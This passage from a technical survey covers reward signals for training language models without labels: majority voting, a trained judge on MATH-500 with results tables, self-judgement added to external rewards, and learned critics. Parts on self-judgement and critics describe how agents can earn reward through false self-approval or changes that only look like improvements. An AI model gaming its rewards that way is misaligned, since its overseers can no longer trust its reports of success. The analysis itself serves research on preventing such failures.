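Some of those methods refine the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives positive rewards only when agreement is strong, and uses negative rewards to rule out unlikely answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the vote for discarding every answer except the most frequent. But both still rely on the model's own answers as evidence, so either can reward a confident mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks answers with tools, which can stop a popular wrong answer from gaining votes in each round.

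Shen and colleagues' method, TRUER, uses a small number of true labels. On MATH-500, they set aside 130 questions with known answers to develop a judge, then used it while the actor trained on the other 370 without labels. The judge scores a solution from 0 to 9. In its own training it earns

1 − 2(p − c)²

where p is the score divided by 9, and c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A confident mistake therefore costs much more than an uncertain score. Training puts extra weight on popular wrong answers and unpopular right ones, where a vote fails.

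When the actor trains, the judge checks the most frequent answer to each question. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most frequent. If it rejects both, the reward has no effect for that question. In the example of 32 samples, the judge would restore the rewards that the true label gives if it rejected the wrong answer shared by 18 samples and accepted the right answer shared by 10.

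On 92,160 answers from one run, the judge cut the number of wrong rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. False positives fell by 73%, though more right answers went unrewarded. In a separate test, training lowered the judge's false acceptance rate from 52% to 18%.

The table compares the actor's accuracy (%) after training with each reward:

| Actor and questions | Judge | Majority vote | Vote with judge | True labels |
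|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC | Qwen3-1.7B | 56.1 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC | Qwen3-4B | 56.1 | 59.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-1.7B | 20.2 | 21.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 20.2 | 24.8 | 24.7 |

The larger judge helped much more than a judge the same size as the actor, so the benefit comes partly from using a stronger model. The competition sets are also small, with 40 questions for AMC and 30 for AIME.

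The harm that training on votes alone can do is clearer with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500. After such training, the model got at least one of 32 samples right on only 67% of questions, compared with 86% after training with the judge and 92% with true labels.

A developer who has 130 labels could also train the actor on them directly. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight labelled mathematics questions, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.7 points. At the same stage of training, a run with 2,048 labelled questions did no better on average across two mathematics benchmarks. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gain from eight questions was only 10.8 points. A few true labels may therefore make majority voting unnecessary for models that are already strong in the subject.

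### Self-judgement beside an external reward

A vote needs final answers that a program can match, which many agent tasks don't produce. Researchers who train agents have therefore combined the agent's judgement of its own work with an external reward:

total reward = external reward + w × self-judgement

*StraTA* (2026) uses self-judgement with a small weight w. Over 50 training steps, the accuracy of the agent's self-judgements, as measured by another language model, rose from 72.6% to 90.1%. These figures therefore measure agreement between the two models, and mistakes they share count as correct.

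A judge's accuracy can also rise without the judge improving. A judge that accepts 90% of good work and 40% of bad work is right 72% of the time if 40% of the work is good, and 87% of the time if 90% of it is good. The work normally gets better during training, so separate rates for rejecting good work and accepting bad work would be more informative than a single accuracy figure.

Combining self-judgement with a larger external reward protects against false self-approval only on tasks that the agent sometimes completes. If success earns 1 and a favourable self-judgement earns 0.1, a failed run can't outscore a successful one. But when all the runs in a group fail, only self-judgement distinguishes them, and GRPO cancels its small weight by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four runs fail and the agent approves one. The approved run gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others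 get −0.58, whether approval is worth 0.1 or 1. Hwang and Hwang cite a 2026 study by Wang in which this effect made agents collapse, while the same signal helped when it entered training separately from the reward.

*RetroAgent* (2026) also combines an agent's self-assessment with external reward, so the same calculation applies if it adds the two before the division.

*ICRL* (2026) rewards a critic when its critique improves the next attempt. In the refund example, the critic is rewarded for saying "the money went to store credit" if the next attempt refunds the card. The monitor in the previous section likewise learned from the measured effect of an interruption. An external check has to score the attempts, because otherwise the critic could be rewarded for changes that only look like improvements.

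This reward makes a critic useful but not necessarily accurate. The critic earns no reward for correctly identifying a fault the actor can't repair, or for correctly judging that the work is already finished. A critic trained only this way may therefore give good advice but be unreliable at deciding when the agent should stop.

The critic for OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, learns from real outcomes, which are sparse because most runs never receive a clear verdict. Once trained, it can judge runs whose outcomes are unknown, as Hong and colleagues' Natural Language Actor-Critic can. The real outcomes tie its scores to success, so its reliability depends on how closely the few runs with known outcomes resemble the rest. If users mostly report failures, for example, the critic will have too few examples of ordinary success to learn from.
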